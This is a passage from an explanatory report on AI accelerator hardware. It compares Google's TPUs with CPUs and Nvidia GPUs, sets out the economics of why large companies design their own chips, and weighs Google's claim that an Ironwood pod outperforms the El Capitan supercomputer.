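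An MLP uses each weight once per request. Google ran MLP0 on batches of 200 requests, so the TPU used each weight 200 times, which is 15% of what it needed to reach its peak speed. That limited MLP0 to about 13.6 trillion operations per second, and it reached 12.3 trillion. The other MLP and the two LSTMs also reused their weights too little. CNN0 applied its weights at many positions, so it used each one 2,888 times with a batch of only eight, and it reached 93% of the TPU's peak.

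CNN1 should also have run near the peak but reached only 15% of it. Some of its layers were too narrow to fill the array, so only about half of the multipliers held useful weights even when the array was working. Four other layers used each weight just 32 times, and the chip spent about 35% of its time waiting for their weights to arrive.

In Google's performance model, quadrupling the memory bandwidth made the TPU three times as fast on average. Quadrupling the clock rate barely sped up the MLPs and LSTMs. The engineers also modelled a TPU with the K80's type of memory and estimated that, including the server's own work, it would run two to three times as fast as the real one.

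Larger batches would have helped too, but users were waiting for answers. MLP0's developers required 99% of responses within 7 milliseconds, and this mattered more for the general chips than for the TPU:

| Processor | Requests/s within about 7 ms | Requests/s with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | 5,482 | 13,194 |
| K80 chip | 13,461 | 36,465 |
| TPU | 225,000 | 280,000 |

With the response-time limit, the TPU was 41 times as fast as the CPU and about 17 times as fast as the GPU. Without it, the TPU was 21 times as fast as the CPU and about 8 times as fast as the GPU. The limit slowed the TPU less because its timing was predictable. CPUs and GPUs have features such as caches that improve average speed but make the slowest responses harder to control. An organisation with no deadline, such as one processing a stored archive overnight, would have gained only about half as much from switching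 to the TPU on this application.

### Performance per watt

Google also reported 30 to 80 times the performance per watt, but this figure excludes the power used by the ordinary CPU server that the TPU plugs into, which sends it instructions and data. With the server's power included, the TPU system did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU system. Excluding the server's power from both the TPU and GPU systems raises these ratios to 41–83 and 25–29.

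The higher figures make sense for a company adding TPUs to servers it would run anyway, but the lower ones are more relevant to a new installation.

Both sets of ratios also assume that the chips are busy. At 10% load on CNN0, the TPU still drew 88% of its full power, while the CPU drew 56%. Earlier research cited in the study found that servers are fully busy less than 10% of the time, so the actual saving on electricity was probably smaller than the ratios suggest. Google attributes the TPU's high power draw at low load to its short development schedule, which left no time to add many energy-saving features.

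### Was the comparison fair?

The CPU was at a disadvantage because it ran the applications in floating point while the TPU used 8-bit integers. Google had written efficient 8-bit CPU code for only one application, which made it run about 3.5 times as fast. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that if all six applications had gained as much, the TPU's lead in performance per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. The same adjustment would cut its lead in speed from about 15–29 times to 4–8 times. That is still a large advantage, but much of the measured lead came from using lower precision, and some of that gain was also available to the CPU.

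The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* (2017) notes that the K80 had no 8-bit arithmetic. The TPU averaged 21.4 trillion operations per second across the six applications. The article gives 92 trillion as its speed on Google's inference work, but that is the chip's peak.

Nvidia objected mainly to the K80's age. Tyson (2017), in *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison*, quotes a blog post in which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that the K80's Kepler architecture dated from 2009 and that Nvidia had never optimised it specifically for deep learning. Huang suggested a newer GPU, the P40, as a better comparison and claimed that it ran inference 26 times as fast as Kepler. Google had reported that the TPU was 13 times as fast as the K80, so the P40 would be about twice as fast as the TPU.

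That division works only if both companies used the same baseline. Google's 13 refers to one of the two chips on a K80 card, with its optional faster clock switched off, and Nvidia ran its own tests. It is still plausible that the P40 was faster, because it had ten times the TPU's memory bandwidth, which had limited the TPU's performance. The P40's peak 8-bit speed, 47 trillion operations per second, was only about half the TPU's.

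The P40 needed much more power to do this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google’s TPU* compares its rated 250 watts with the TPU's 75. If the P40 was twice as fast, the TPU still did about 1.7 times as much work per watt, even though it was made on a 28-nanometre process and the P40 on a newer 16-nanometre one. The article estimates that Nvidia's move from 28 to 16 nanometres alone doubled performance per watt. The smaller P4, also rated at 75 watts, had a little less than half the P40's speed, which would make it slightly slower than the TPU.

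Google's engineers had already explained in their study that they left out the P40 because it wasn't available in early 2015. NVIDIA (2016) planned to release the P40 in October 2016, more than a year after the TPU entered service. Google also said it could not deploy the P40 because the chip's internal memory lacked the error protection Google required. The 2017 study is good evidence that Google made a sensible choice in 2015, given what it could buy. But a GPU less than two years newer may have overtaken the TPU, so the study is weak evidence that custom chips are inherently 15 times as fast as GPUs.

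### GPUs gain matrix units

In May 2017, Nvidia announced Volta, its first GPU architecture with Tensor Cores. FedScoop's *The Era of AI Computing*, written by Nvidia, lists a peak of 120 trillion operations per second for a Volta GPU, five times that of the previous generation, and 45 trillion for Google's TPU v2. Per chip, the GPU had 2.7 times the peak of the TPU v2, a custom chip launched the same month. But Google puts four TPUs on each board, and four TPU v2s had a combined peak of about 180 trillion.

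Dettmers (2018), in *TPUs vs GPUs for Transformers (BERT)*, estimated how fast the two kinds of chip would run BERT's matrix multiplications. GPUs were slightly faster than TPUs at a batch size of 128 and significantly faster below it, while TPUs did relatively better on larger batches. BERT's developers had chosen matrix sizes that suited the TPU. Dettmers calculated the running times from memory bandwidth rather than measuring them, and expected the estimates to be within about 30% of the real values, so they are best read as showing rough parity.

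Volta's peak was 43 times that of the K80 chip in Google's test, although the K80 used 32-bit numbers and Volta's Tensor Cores multiply 16-bit ones. CPUs improved far more slowly, by 10% a year according to Nvidia and about 3% a year over the same period according to Hennessy and Patterson. Even at Nvidia's rate, a CPU would have become only 21% faster in two years.

### Where the TPU's hundredfold gain came from

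Google's chips have also improved enormously since then. The 2026 paper by Jouppi and colleagues on five TPU generations reports that peak performance per chip rose 100-fold between TPU v2 in 2017 and Ironwood in 2025. The paper's figures make it possible to divide this into three parts:

- Ironwood's peak uses 8-bit arithmetic and TPU v2's uses 16-bit. At 16 bits on both, the gain is 50-fold, so lower precision contributed a factor of 2.
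- A full Ironwood pod has a rated power 123 times that of a TPU v2 pod, but 36 times as many chips. Each chip, with its share of the other equipment, therefore draws about 3.4 times as much power.
- The remaining factor, about 14.7, is more 16-bit arithmetic per watt.

Multiplying the three factors gives 100. The first two benefit Google, but they don't let the chip do more arithmetic at a given precision per unit of energy.

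The 14.7 figure reflects both better design and better manufacturing, which are hard to separate. TPU v2 used a 16-nanometre process, and later chips used finer ones. Since the basic design barely changed, manufacturing probably accounts for a large share. But Ironwood's larger systolic arrays, with 256×256 cells instead of 128×128, also save energy by reusing each number more often.

Peak speed at 16 bits rose tenfold between TPU v2 and v5p (2023). Google quadrupled the number of arithmetic cells, and dividing the peak by the number of operations per cycle suggests that the clock became 2.5 times as fast. Ironwood's peak is five times as high as v5p's. Putting two processor dies in each package accounts for about a factor of two, and the rest of the increase is harder to trace.

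The accelerator wall is the theory that after a special-purpose chip's first couple of generations, most further improvement comes from Moore's law and little from design. Jouppi and colleagues argue that TPUs have got past it, and point out that a whole pod's peak performance rose 3,600-fold. However, a factor of 36 comes from having more chips. Making 9,216 chips work together is a serious engineering achievement, but it doesn't show that the individual chips got past the wall. Testing that would require knowing how much of the factor of 14.7 came from manufacturing.

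These are also peak figures. The paper uses measured performance in one comparison, which estimates the carbon dioxide emitted per operation actually performed. Emissions from electricity per operation fell about 3.7-fold from v5p to Ironwood, while peak performance per watt rose 5.6-fold. If the electricity was equally clean in both cases, efficiency on real workloads improved about two thirds as much as peak efficiency.

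### Custom chips against GPUs in 2026

The 2017 study called for a benchmark suite that could run on many kinds of hardware. MLPerf, which a group of companies and universities launched the following year, became the industry standard. Chip makers and cloud companies choose which tests to enter, run them on their own machines, and submit the results for others to review. The results do not include prices, so they can show that one system is faster than another on a given model, but not which is better value.

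InferenceX, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, does estimate cost. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) published the benchmark's first results for Ironwood in September 2026. It compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight language model with 397 billion weights. All three chips used 8-bit floating point (FP8), with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

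| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, when each user gets 20 per second | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens, when each user gets 100 per second | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Average wait for the first token, with 256 requests at once | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

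At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood was about 5% faster than either GPU. It produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Nearly all of that advantage comes from price. SemiAnalysis estimates that an Ironwood chip costs about 30% less per hour than a B200. This was Ironwood's best result. It was slower than the GPUs over most of the range, and at a median response time of around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper per token.

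Nvidia keeps its lead when customers use 4-bit arithmetic (FP4), which Ironwood doesn't support in hardware. FP4 loses some quality compared with FP8, so which comparison is fairer depends on whether a customer would accept that loss. The main test also left out two techniques that speed up inference: using separate groups of chips for prompts and answers, and predicting several tokens at once. Google uses the first internally but hasn't finished a version for outside customers. In a separate test where a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips used the first technique and Ironwood didn't, the GB300 gave about 30% more performance per dollar at medium response times, even though SemiAnalysis used Google's lower internal cost for Ironwood.

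SemiAnalysis is independent of both chip makers, but it sells research on the AI chip market, and its cost figures come from its own cost model. Google is trying to sell TPUs to outside customers, so it would benefit from a good result. Its engineers tuned the TPU software, which was still in private testing, and Google picked Qwen3.5 as the first model to optimise.

The choice of model matters because Ironwood's large arrays suit some models better than others. Parts of the attention calculation in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, could use at most 25% of the array, because the model works with blocks 64 numbers wide and the array is 256 wide. A GPU's smaller matrix units lose almost no capacity on such a model. Ibarra and colleagues expect Google to start with models that fit the hardware well, so Ironwood might do worse on a random selection of popular models.

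Software can also change the results quickly. In one test on a much smaller model, changing the size of the blocks that the TPU reads and processes made text generation 49% faster on the same hardware. That gain is about as large as Ironwood's best lead over the B200 in tokens per dollar. Nvidia's software will keep improving too, so these ratios could be quite different in a year.

### Large language models on CPUs

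The gap between AI chips and CPUs is much larger, but its size depends on how many people are using the model. For a single user, the ratio of their memory bandwidths gives a rough estimate.

A server CPU with twelve channels of DDR5 memory, each making 6 billion transfers of 8 bytes per second, can read 576 gigabytes per second. An H100 reads 3,350, about 6 times as much, and Ironwood reads 7,300, about 13 times as much. A desktop computer with two such channels and no graphics card reads 96 gigabytes per second, so the H100 reads about 35 times as much. These estimates assume that each machine runs the same model at the same precision and can fit it in memory. Real chips don't reach their full bandwidth, so measured ratios would differ somewhat.

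The CPU falls further behind when it processes a long prompt or serves many users, because arithmetic speed then matters more. A hypothetical CPU capable of 50 trillion 16-bit operations per second would have about a twentieth of the H100's peak speed. Actual CPUs vary a lot, partly because Intel has included matrix units in its server CPUs since 2023.

Test conditions can easily exaggerate the CPU's disadvantage. Fathom, a benchmark suite from around the same time as Google's 2017 study, seemed to contradict it by showing GPUs running inference much faster than CPUs. Google's engineers explained that Fathom used a CPU with only four cores, did not use the CPU's SIMD instructions, and set no limit on response time. Purpose-built chips had a large lead as early as 1995, when researchers began using workstations with a custom neural-network chip called T0, which ran inference 25 times as fast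 as an ordinary workstation of the period.

### The ratios side by side

In this table, a ratio above 1 means that the first chip did better. "Peak" means that nobody ran a workload.

| Chips compared | Workload | Precision | Date | Ratio | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU / Haswell CPU | Six Google applications | 8-bit / mostly 32-bit | 2015 chips, published 2017 | 15–29 in speed; 17–34 per watt with the server, 41–83 without | Google, measured |
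| First TPU / Haswell CPU | The same | 8-bit on both | 2017 | About 4–8 in speed; 12–24 per watt without the server | Extrapolated from one application |
| First TPU / one K80 chip | The same | 8-bit / 32-bit | 2015 chips, published 2017 | 13–15 in speed; 14–16 per watt with the server, 25–29 without | Google, measured |
| P40 GPU / first TPU | Inference | 8-bit | 2017 | About 2 in speed; about 0.6 per watt | Nvidia's claim and rated power |
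| Volta GPU / TPU v2 | Peak | 16-bit multiplication | 2017 | 2.7 | Nvidia |
| TPU / GPU | BERT, batch size 128 | 16-bit | 2018 | About 1 | Dettmers, modelled |
| Ironwood / TPU v2 | Peak | 8-bit / 16-bit | 2025 / 2017 | 100 (50 at 16 bits) | Google |
| Ironwood / B200 | Qwen3.5 397B, Ironwood's best result | FP8 | September 2026 | 1.05 in speed; 1.50 per dollar | SemiAnalysis, measured speed and modelled cost |
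| Ironwood / B300 | The same | FP8 | September 2026 | 1.05 in speed; 1.96 per dollar | SemiAnalysis, measured speed and modelled cost |
| H100 / server CPU with 12 DDR5 channels | Text generation for one user | Same on both | Current server memory | About 6 | Estimated from memory bandwidth |
| H100 / desktop CPU with 2 DDR5 channels | Text generation for one user | Same on both | Current desktop memory | About 35 | Estimated from memory bandwidth |

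## Why do large technology companies design their own chips?

Google's engineers began discussing special hardware for the company's data centres in 2006, but for years they saw little point in it because the few applications that could have used it could run on spare capacity in ordinary servers for almost nothing. They changed their minds after a projection in 2013, according to the 2017 TPU study by Jouppi and colleagues. If people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks would double the computing that Google's data centres had to do. Doing that work on CPUs would have required Google to buy enough servers to roughly double the number it had.

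Google started a rush project to design an inference chip, the TPU, and bought GPUs for training. It aimed for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. The team had the chip in use 15 months later, partly because it kept the design simple. The TPU plugged into existing servers the way a graphics card does, and the team saved time by leaving out circuitry for skipping zeros.

Custom chips are no longer close to ten times as fast as GPUs, since even Ironwood's best result was only about 5% faster than Nvidia's B200. Companies now design their own chips mostly for other reasons, starting with Nvidia's prices.

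### Nvidia's profit margin

Nvidia had a gross margin of 75% in the quarter to July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's Maia 300 swaps raw compute for a 2.5x memory bandwidth gain*. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the goods, so at 75% a buyer pays four times what the product costs to make. About $49 billion of that quarter's revenue came from hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta that own large numbers of data centres. If the same margin applied to their purchases, they paid about $37 billion more that quarter than the hardware cost to make.

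They could not have kept all of that by designing their own chips. Nvidia pays its engineers and programmers out of its gross margin, and a company with its own chip has to pay engineers too. Google and OpenAI also pay the chip company Broadcom to do part of the design work and arrange production, and Broadcom makes a profit on that.

The margin still bothers buyers. In a 2022 internal email, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained that the company was "a very thin layer on top of Nvidia", according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Hits Highest Level This Year*.

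Several people have estimated the savings, but most of them have a commercial interest. Microsoft told investors that its Maia 200 chip was 30% to 40% cheaper to operate than Nvidia's best hardware when running OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, claims early samples of OpenAI's Jalapeño cut inference costs by about half compared with a typical AI GPU. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026), says TPUs cost about 30% less than Nvidia's GPUs and have competitive throughput. This is the lowest of the three estimates, and it matches SemiAnalysis's estimate of the difference in hourly cost between Ironwood and the B200.

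### How many chips does it take to break even?

Designing a chip costs the same whether the company then makes a thousand or a million. The number it has to use before the project pays for itself is

chips needed = fixed design cost / saving per chip

Observer's *Microsoft’s Maia Chip Targets A.I. Inference as Big Tech Rethinks Training* (2026) gives reported prices of $30,000 to $70,000 for Nvidia's top GPUs. If a GPU costs $40,000 and an equally fast custom chip costs 30% less, each custom chip saves $12,000.

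The design cost is harder to estimate. The Indian Express' *What is OpenAI and Broadcom’s ‘Jalapeño’ AI chip* says it can reach tens of millions of dollars, which looks low for a leading chip once software is included. A team of 500 people costing $400,000 each per year (both assumptions) would cost $500 million over two and a half years.

The saving also depends on how much work the custom chip does. If it does only 80% as much as the GPU, it replaces $32,000 worth of GPU, and the saving falls to $4,000.

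| Fixed design cost (assumed) | Chips needed if the custom chip matches the GPU | Chips needed if it does 80% as much work |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 4,200 | 12,500 |
| $500 million | 42,000 | 125,000 |
| $2 billion | 167,000 | 500,000 |

At 70% of the GPU's performance the saving is zero, and no number of chips would pay for the design.

Microsoft has made tens of thousands of Maia 200s, so on the middle row it could be above or below the break-even point. It has been negotiating with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, for more than 300,000 of the next model in 2027. Google planned to make over 3 million TPUs in 2026. At that volume, even a $2 billion design cost adds less than $700 per chip.

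This is why mostly very large companies design their own AI chips. A firm that needs 5,000 accelerators should nearly always buy or rent them. For Google, the design cost hardly matters compared with whether the chip keeps up with Nvidia's.

A company with its own chip may also get a better price on the GPUs it still buys. Jack Gold, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Microsoft launches custom AI, server chips for Azure* when the first Maia came out in 2023, expected the competition to lower prices. If a company spends $20 billion a year on GPUs, a 2% discount is worth $400 million, which would pay for most of a $500 million chip project. Large buyers don't publish their discounts, so it's hard to know how much they save this way.

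### Getting enough chips

Nvidia can't make enough GPUs to meet demand. Business Standard's *Microsoft plans to ramp up AI chip output* (2026) cites short supply and high prices as reasons companies are looking for alternatives. In 2023, Microsoft gave diversifying its supply chain as a motive. *Beyond Nvidia* (Kumari, 2026) adds that companies with their own chips may be able to plan capacity more predictably.

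However, companies that design their own chips to avoid waiting for Nvidia's still have to wait for manufacturing capacity and memory. TSMC makes the processors for both Microsoft's Maia 300 and Nvidia. The Maia 300 and Nvidia's Rubin GPU each need 288 GB of HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory. Microsoft wants capacity for more than a million Maia 300s, but component supplies and its talks with TSMC could limit production, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft plans to unveil next-gen AI chip in September*. Google is also short of memory and manufacturing capacity, and customers have already contracted for every TPU it has available. Tan expects chip shortages to ease only around 2028 or 2029.

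A company that designs its own chip can reserve factory capacity and memory directly instead of depending on how Nvidia divides its output among customers. However, this doesn't increase total capacity.

A company that wants a second supplier can also buy from AMD, which is cheaper than designing its own chip. Martin (2026) notes in *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all support AMD's latest GPU, the MI455X. Fear of depending on Nvidia therefore doesn't by itself explain why a company would design a chip.

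### Designing for a known workload

Nvidia has to sell to thousands of customers with different needs, while Google and Microsoft know in detail what their own data centres run. The companies used that knowledge to design the chips they announced in 2026.

The ratio of a chip's peak speed to its memory bandwidth shows whether the design favours training or text generation. The figures below come from StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, TechRadar, Tom's Hardware and Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft Maia 300*. The speeds are for 4-bit arithmetic, so the ratios in the last column aren't comparable with the H100's 295 operations per byte at 16 bits.

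| Chip | Main use | Peak 4-bit speed (thousand trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | FLOPs per byte for full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | Training | 12.6 | 6.5 | 1,900 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | Both | 15 | 8 | 1,900 |
| Google TPU 8i | Inference | 10.1 | 8.6 | 1,200 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Inference | 13.4 | 15.4 | 870 |
| Microsoft Maia 300 | Inference | 13.8 | 18 | 770 |

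All three inference chips have more memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic capacity than Blackwell Ultra. Part of the difference is due to newer memory, since Jalapeño and the Maia 300 use HBM4 and Blackwell Ultra uses an older type. The two TPUs make a fairer comparison because they use the same generation of memory. Google gave the 8i about a third more bandwidth and a fifth less arithmetic capacity than the 8t.

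Until 2026, each generation of Google's TPU mostly had a single design. The eighth generation has two, the 8t and the 8i, which use different chips and connect them differently. In an 8t pod, each chip links to six neighbours, which suits training because the chips mostly pass data around in rings. However, many large models consist of separate parts called experts, spread across many chips, and each token has to reach the few experts that will process it. In a group of 1,024 chips with six neighbours each, a token might need as many as 16 hops. The 8i's network reduces the maximum to seven.

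The 8i also has 384 MB of fast memory on the chip, three times as much as Ironwood, so that it can keep part of the key-value cache there. The cache for a 4,000-token conversation with Llama 3 8B takes up 540 MB, which is too much for one chip's fast memory. All 1,024 chips together could hold the caches for about 700 such conversations, or more with models that compress their caches. Google claims that the 8i gives 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood on language-model inference.

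In November 2026 Google announced two TPU variants, both due in 2027. The 8tx works with an AMD processor to keep data encrypted while the computer is using it, for customers such as government agencies. The 8i Max combines two TPUs in one package for tasks with very long contexts. Both are rearrangements of existing silicon, so Google can serve a narrower market without paying for a whole new design, and it needs to sell fewer of each variant to cover its costs.

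Microsoft's Maia 300 has 36% more peak arithmetic throughput than the Maia 200 but 2.5 times the memory bandwidth, so it needs only about half as many operations per byte read from memory to run at full speed. ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Announces Next-Generation Custom AI Chip Maia 300 For AI Inference* (2026) reports that Microsoft based the design on its experience of running the Maia 200, and that it now regards moving data as the main bottleneck in large inference systems. Microsoft expects a rack of Maia 300s to produce up to seven times as many tokens as a rack of Maia 200s. The new rack holds 96 chips and the old one 48, so the expected output per chip is up to 3.5 times as high.

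**Amazon** uses its Trainium chips for training and inference. It claims that Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, will have ten times the 4-bit speed of Trainium3 and five times the memory bandwidth. That would double the number of operations per byte needed for full speed, while Microsoft has halved that number. Trainium2 and Trainium3 use systolic arrays, like Google's TPU, but have extra hardware that skips zeros when they follow a fixed pattern. Google has decided that this isn't worth the added circuitry.

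**Meta.** Meta designs chips called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator). Early versions ran the models that rank posts and advertisements. These models rely on scattered table lookups, which don't suit GPUs or systolic arrays. Meta makes far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, and it has become a customer for Google's TPUs.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip has a peak speed at 4 bits that is almost four times its peak at 8 bits, compared with a factor of two for most chips. OpenAI is betting on models that run well at 4 bits, and it is well placed to do so because it trains the models. The chip also has 64 processing sections, each paired with its own portion of memory, so data travels shorter and more predictable distances. OpenAI says early tests show substantially better performance per watt than the best current chips.

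These designs suit their intended work, but chips take so long to develop that the companies had to guess what that work would be. Andrew Wall, who runs Microsoft's Maia programme, explains in Techzine's *Microsoft's Azure Maia chief on the complex future of AI compute* that the company placed the Maia 200 between a GPU and a highly specialised chip. Microsoft gave up some efficiency on today's models in case future models are different. An AI developer knows more than an outside chip maker about the models it will release in two years, but its knowledge is probably still incomplete.

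Nvidia can specialise as well. It paid $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a start-up whose chips generate text very quickly, and it now sells systems aimed at inference. If Nvidia continues to specialise, custom chips will have less of an advantage from being designed for particular workloads.

### When electricity is the limit

Microsoft expects the Maia 300 to produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems", according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip In A Bid To Cut Dependence* (2026). Nobody outside Microsoft has tested this, and Microsoft didn't name the GPU. Hardwareluxx instead reports the 40% as an improvement over the Maia 200.

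Even if the figure is right, the saving on electricity is fairly small. A full rack of 96 chips draws up to 167 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per chip. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one chip non-stop at that power for five years costs about $6,100. A GPU system that needed 40% more power for the same output would add about $2,400 to that, a fifth of the $12,000 saved on the purchase price in the earlier example.

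Efficiency is worth much more to a company that can't get more electricity. One gigawatt can power about 575,000 Maia 300s, not counting cooling. If Microsoft's claim holds, those chips would do as much work as GPUs drawing 1.4 gigawatts. The company could then sell 40% more output from the same site, or avoid waiting years for another power connection.

### Software and delays

Nvidia's strongest defence is CUDA, the software platform for running code on its GPUs. Much of the AI industry has built its applications around CUDA, so moving to another chip means adapting and retuning that code.

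TPUs work best with Google's own programming tools. Until recently, code written in PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, had to go through a translation layer, and parts of the TPU's software are still closed to outsiders. The firm Jump Trading tested TPUs for several years before it signed a larger contract. It now has thousands of them, but its chief technology officer says it still trains mainly on Nvidia's chips. Microsoft has tried to make switching to Maia easier. In *Maia 200*, Guthrie describes a software kit that supports PyTorch and Triton, a language for writing accelerator code without CUDA.

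CUDA matters less for a company's own products. Someone who asks Microsoft's Copilot a question doesn't care which chip produces the answer, and Microsoft needs to adapt only a few models to serve millions of people. This may be why Microsoft is starting with its own services, and why custom chips have spread faster inside the hyperscalers than among their cloud customers.

Delays are a more serious threat to the economics because Nvidia keeps releasing better GPUs. The Maia programme fell behind after early tests missed Microsoft's internal performance targets, and by August 2026 the Maia 200 was running in only two data centres. If GPUs improve by 30% per dollar in a year and the custom chip in the earlier example arrives a year late, it will do only 77% as much work as a $40,000 GPU, and the saving per chip will fall from $12,000 to about $2,800. A $500 million project would then need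 nearly 180,000 chips to break even instead of 42,000.

Jalapeño's designers took nine months to reach tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. An advanced chip normally takes two to three years, according to HotHardware. OpenAI credits its own AI models with speeding up the work. If other companies can repeat this, they won't have to guess as far ahead, and fewer chips will be late. But one fast project doesn't show that they can, and the next Jalapeño is reportedly not due until 2028.

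Kumari lists further costs that the purchase price may not reflect, including faulty chips from the production line and data-centre equipment built to fit the new chip. Any of these could cancel out a 30% saving.

### Why they still buy from Nvidia

Amazon plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years, according to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*. TechRadar puts Amazon's purchases at more than 3 million by mid-2028, a total that may include earlier orders. Amazon says it installs an AI chip every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year. If that rate covers all brands and stays constant, the 2 million Nvidia GPUs would make up about 44% of the AI chips Amazon installs over those two years. Their share of the computing power could be quite different, because the chips aren't equally fast.

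Amazon rents computers to other companies, many of which have CUDA code and want Nvidia GPUs. Because chips are in short supply, it also makes sense for Amazon to take as many as it can get, whether from Nvidia or from its own designs.

Other companies depend on Nvidia even more. Nvidia's hardware still handles most of the computing for Microsoft's Copilot products, and analysts at Evercore ISI estimate that Microsoft's own Maia chips will account for only about 10% of its AI chip spending by early 2027. OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia for training, which its own Jalapeño chip can't do.

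Google has gone furthest in replacing bought chips with its own. Epoch AI estimates that Google had more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, and attributes this to Google's TPUs. TPUs therefore probably supply most of Google's AI computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, although Google also buys Nvidia GPUs and offers the new Rubin generation to its cloud customers. Google rents many of its TPUs to companies such as Anthropic. In 2026 it also began selling complete TPU systems for customers' own data centres, so a growing number of TPUs are outside Google's fleet.

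## Is an AI pod faster than the fastest supercomputer?

At equal precision, El Capitan's peak computing power is about twice that of a full pod of 9,216 Ironwood TPUs, Google's AI chips. When Google announced Ironwood in April 2025, it claimed that a pod had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, but it compared the two at different precisions.

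Google's *Ironwood* (2025) gives 42.5 exaFLOP/s for the pod and 1.7 for El Capitan. Data Center Dynamics (2025) gives El Capitan's speed as 1.742 exaFLOP/s, which makes the pod's figure 24.4 times higher, but the two figures measure different things. The pod's figure is a peak for 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), calculated by multiplying the rated speed of one chip by 9,216, the number of chips in the pod (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025, *Ironwood*). El Capitan's figure is the speed it reached on a real calculation in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64).

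Timothy Prickett Morgan of The Next Platform called the comparison "perfectly silly", according to TechRadar's *Google says its AI behemoth is 24x faster than the world's best* (2025). He worked out what both machines could do at the same precision. The figures in this table are his, except for the power and the 64-bit speeds.

| | Ironwood pod | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 9,216 | 44,544 |
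| Peak at 8 bits (exaFLOP/s) | 42.5 | 87.4 |
| Peak at 16 bits (exaFLOP/s) | 21.3 | 43.7 |
| Peak at 64 bits (exaFLOP/s) | Not in Google's announcement | About 2.75 |
| Achieved at 64 bits in 2025 (exaFLOP/s) | No score | 1.742 |
| Power (megawatts) | Nearly 10 | 29.7 |
| Estimated cost to build | $445 million | $600 million |

El Capitan's 8-bit peak is 50 times the figure Google used for it. Using 8-bit precision accounts for a factor of about 32, and using peak rather than achieved speed accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6.

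El Capitan has a higher total 8-bit peak because it has nearly five times as many accelerators, but one Ironwood chip has 2.4 times the 8-bit peak of one of El Capitan's MI300As. The pod also has about 1.4 times as much 8-bit peak per megawatt. This ratio is rough because El Capitan's power figure comes from a benchmark run and Google gives only an approximate figure for the pod.

Prickett Morgan estimates that El Capitan costs $14 per trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with $21 for the pod. But he notes that nobody gets better prices on supercomputers than the US Department of Energy, so another buyer might not see the same difference.

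None of these figures include the network, where the pod probably has a large advantage. An Ironwood chip can exchange 1.2 terabytes per second with other chips, or 600 gigabytes per second in each direction. El Capitan uses a network called Slingshot-11, as does Aurora, another US government supercomputer. *AERIS* (2025), which describes a weather model trained on Aurora, lists eight links of 25 gigabytes per second for every six GPUs. That is about 33 gigabytes per second per GPU in each direction, roughly an eighteenth of Ironwood's speed. Training wouldn't be 18 times as fast on the pod, because the two networks have different layouts, but the difference could still matter a lot for a large model whose parts have to exchange data constantly.

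El Capitan may therefore be faster or slower than the pod at training a given model, and no one has published a test of both. The dispute is of little use for judging general-purpose hardware, because Google compared two large collections of accelerators. *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory* (Dongarra, 2026) attributes more than 99% of El Capitan's performance to its GPUs.

### How the supercomputer benchmarks work

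The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by their speed on the High Performance Linpack (HPL) benchmark. HPL solves a very large system of n linear equations with n unknowns in 64-bit arithmetic. This takes about ⅔n³ operations, mostly in matrix multiplications, as in a neural network.

The fastest supercomputer is currently LineShine, in Shenzhen, China. Its run solved about 37.6 million equations (Dongarra, 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*). Solving them took 3.6×10²² operations, or about four and a half hours at the 2.198 exaFLOP/s that LineShine achieved. The matrix fills 11.3 petabytes, nearly all of the machine's ordinary memory.

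HPL tests more than arithmetic speed. *Colossus versus El Capitan* explains that the matrices shrink during the run and each multiplication has to wait for the one before it. Near the end, network delays limit the speed. The machine also has to run for hours without crashing and produce a correct answer.

A newer benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets the computer use lower precision in intermediate steps as long as it reaches the same answer. The computer does most of the calculation in 16-bit arithmetic and then corrects the result, a method called iterative refinement. For example, suppose a machine has to solve 3x = 1 but can only calculate 1/3 to two digits, as 0.33.

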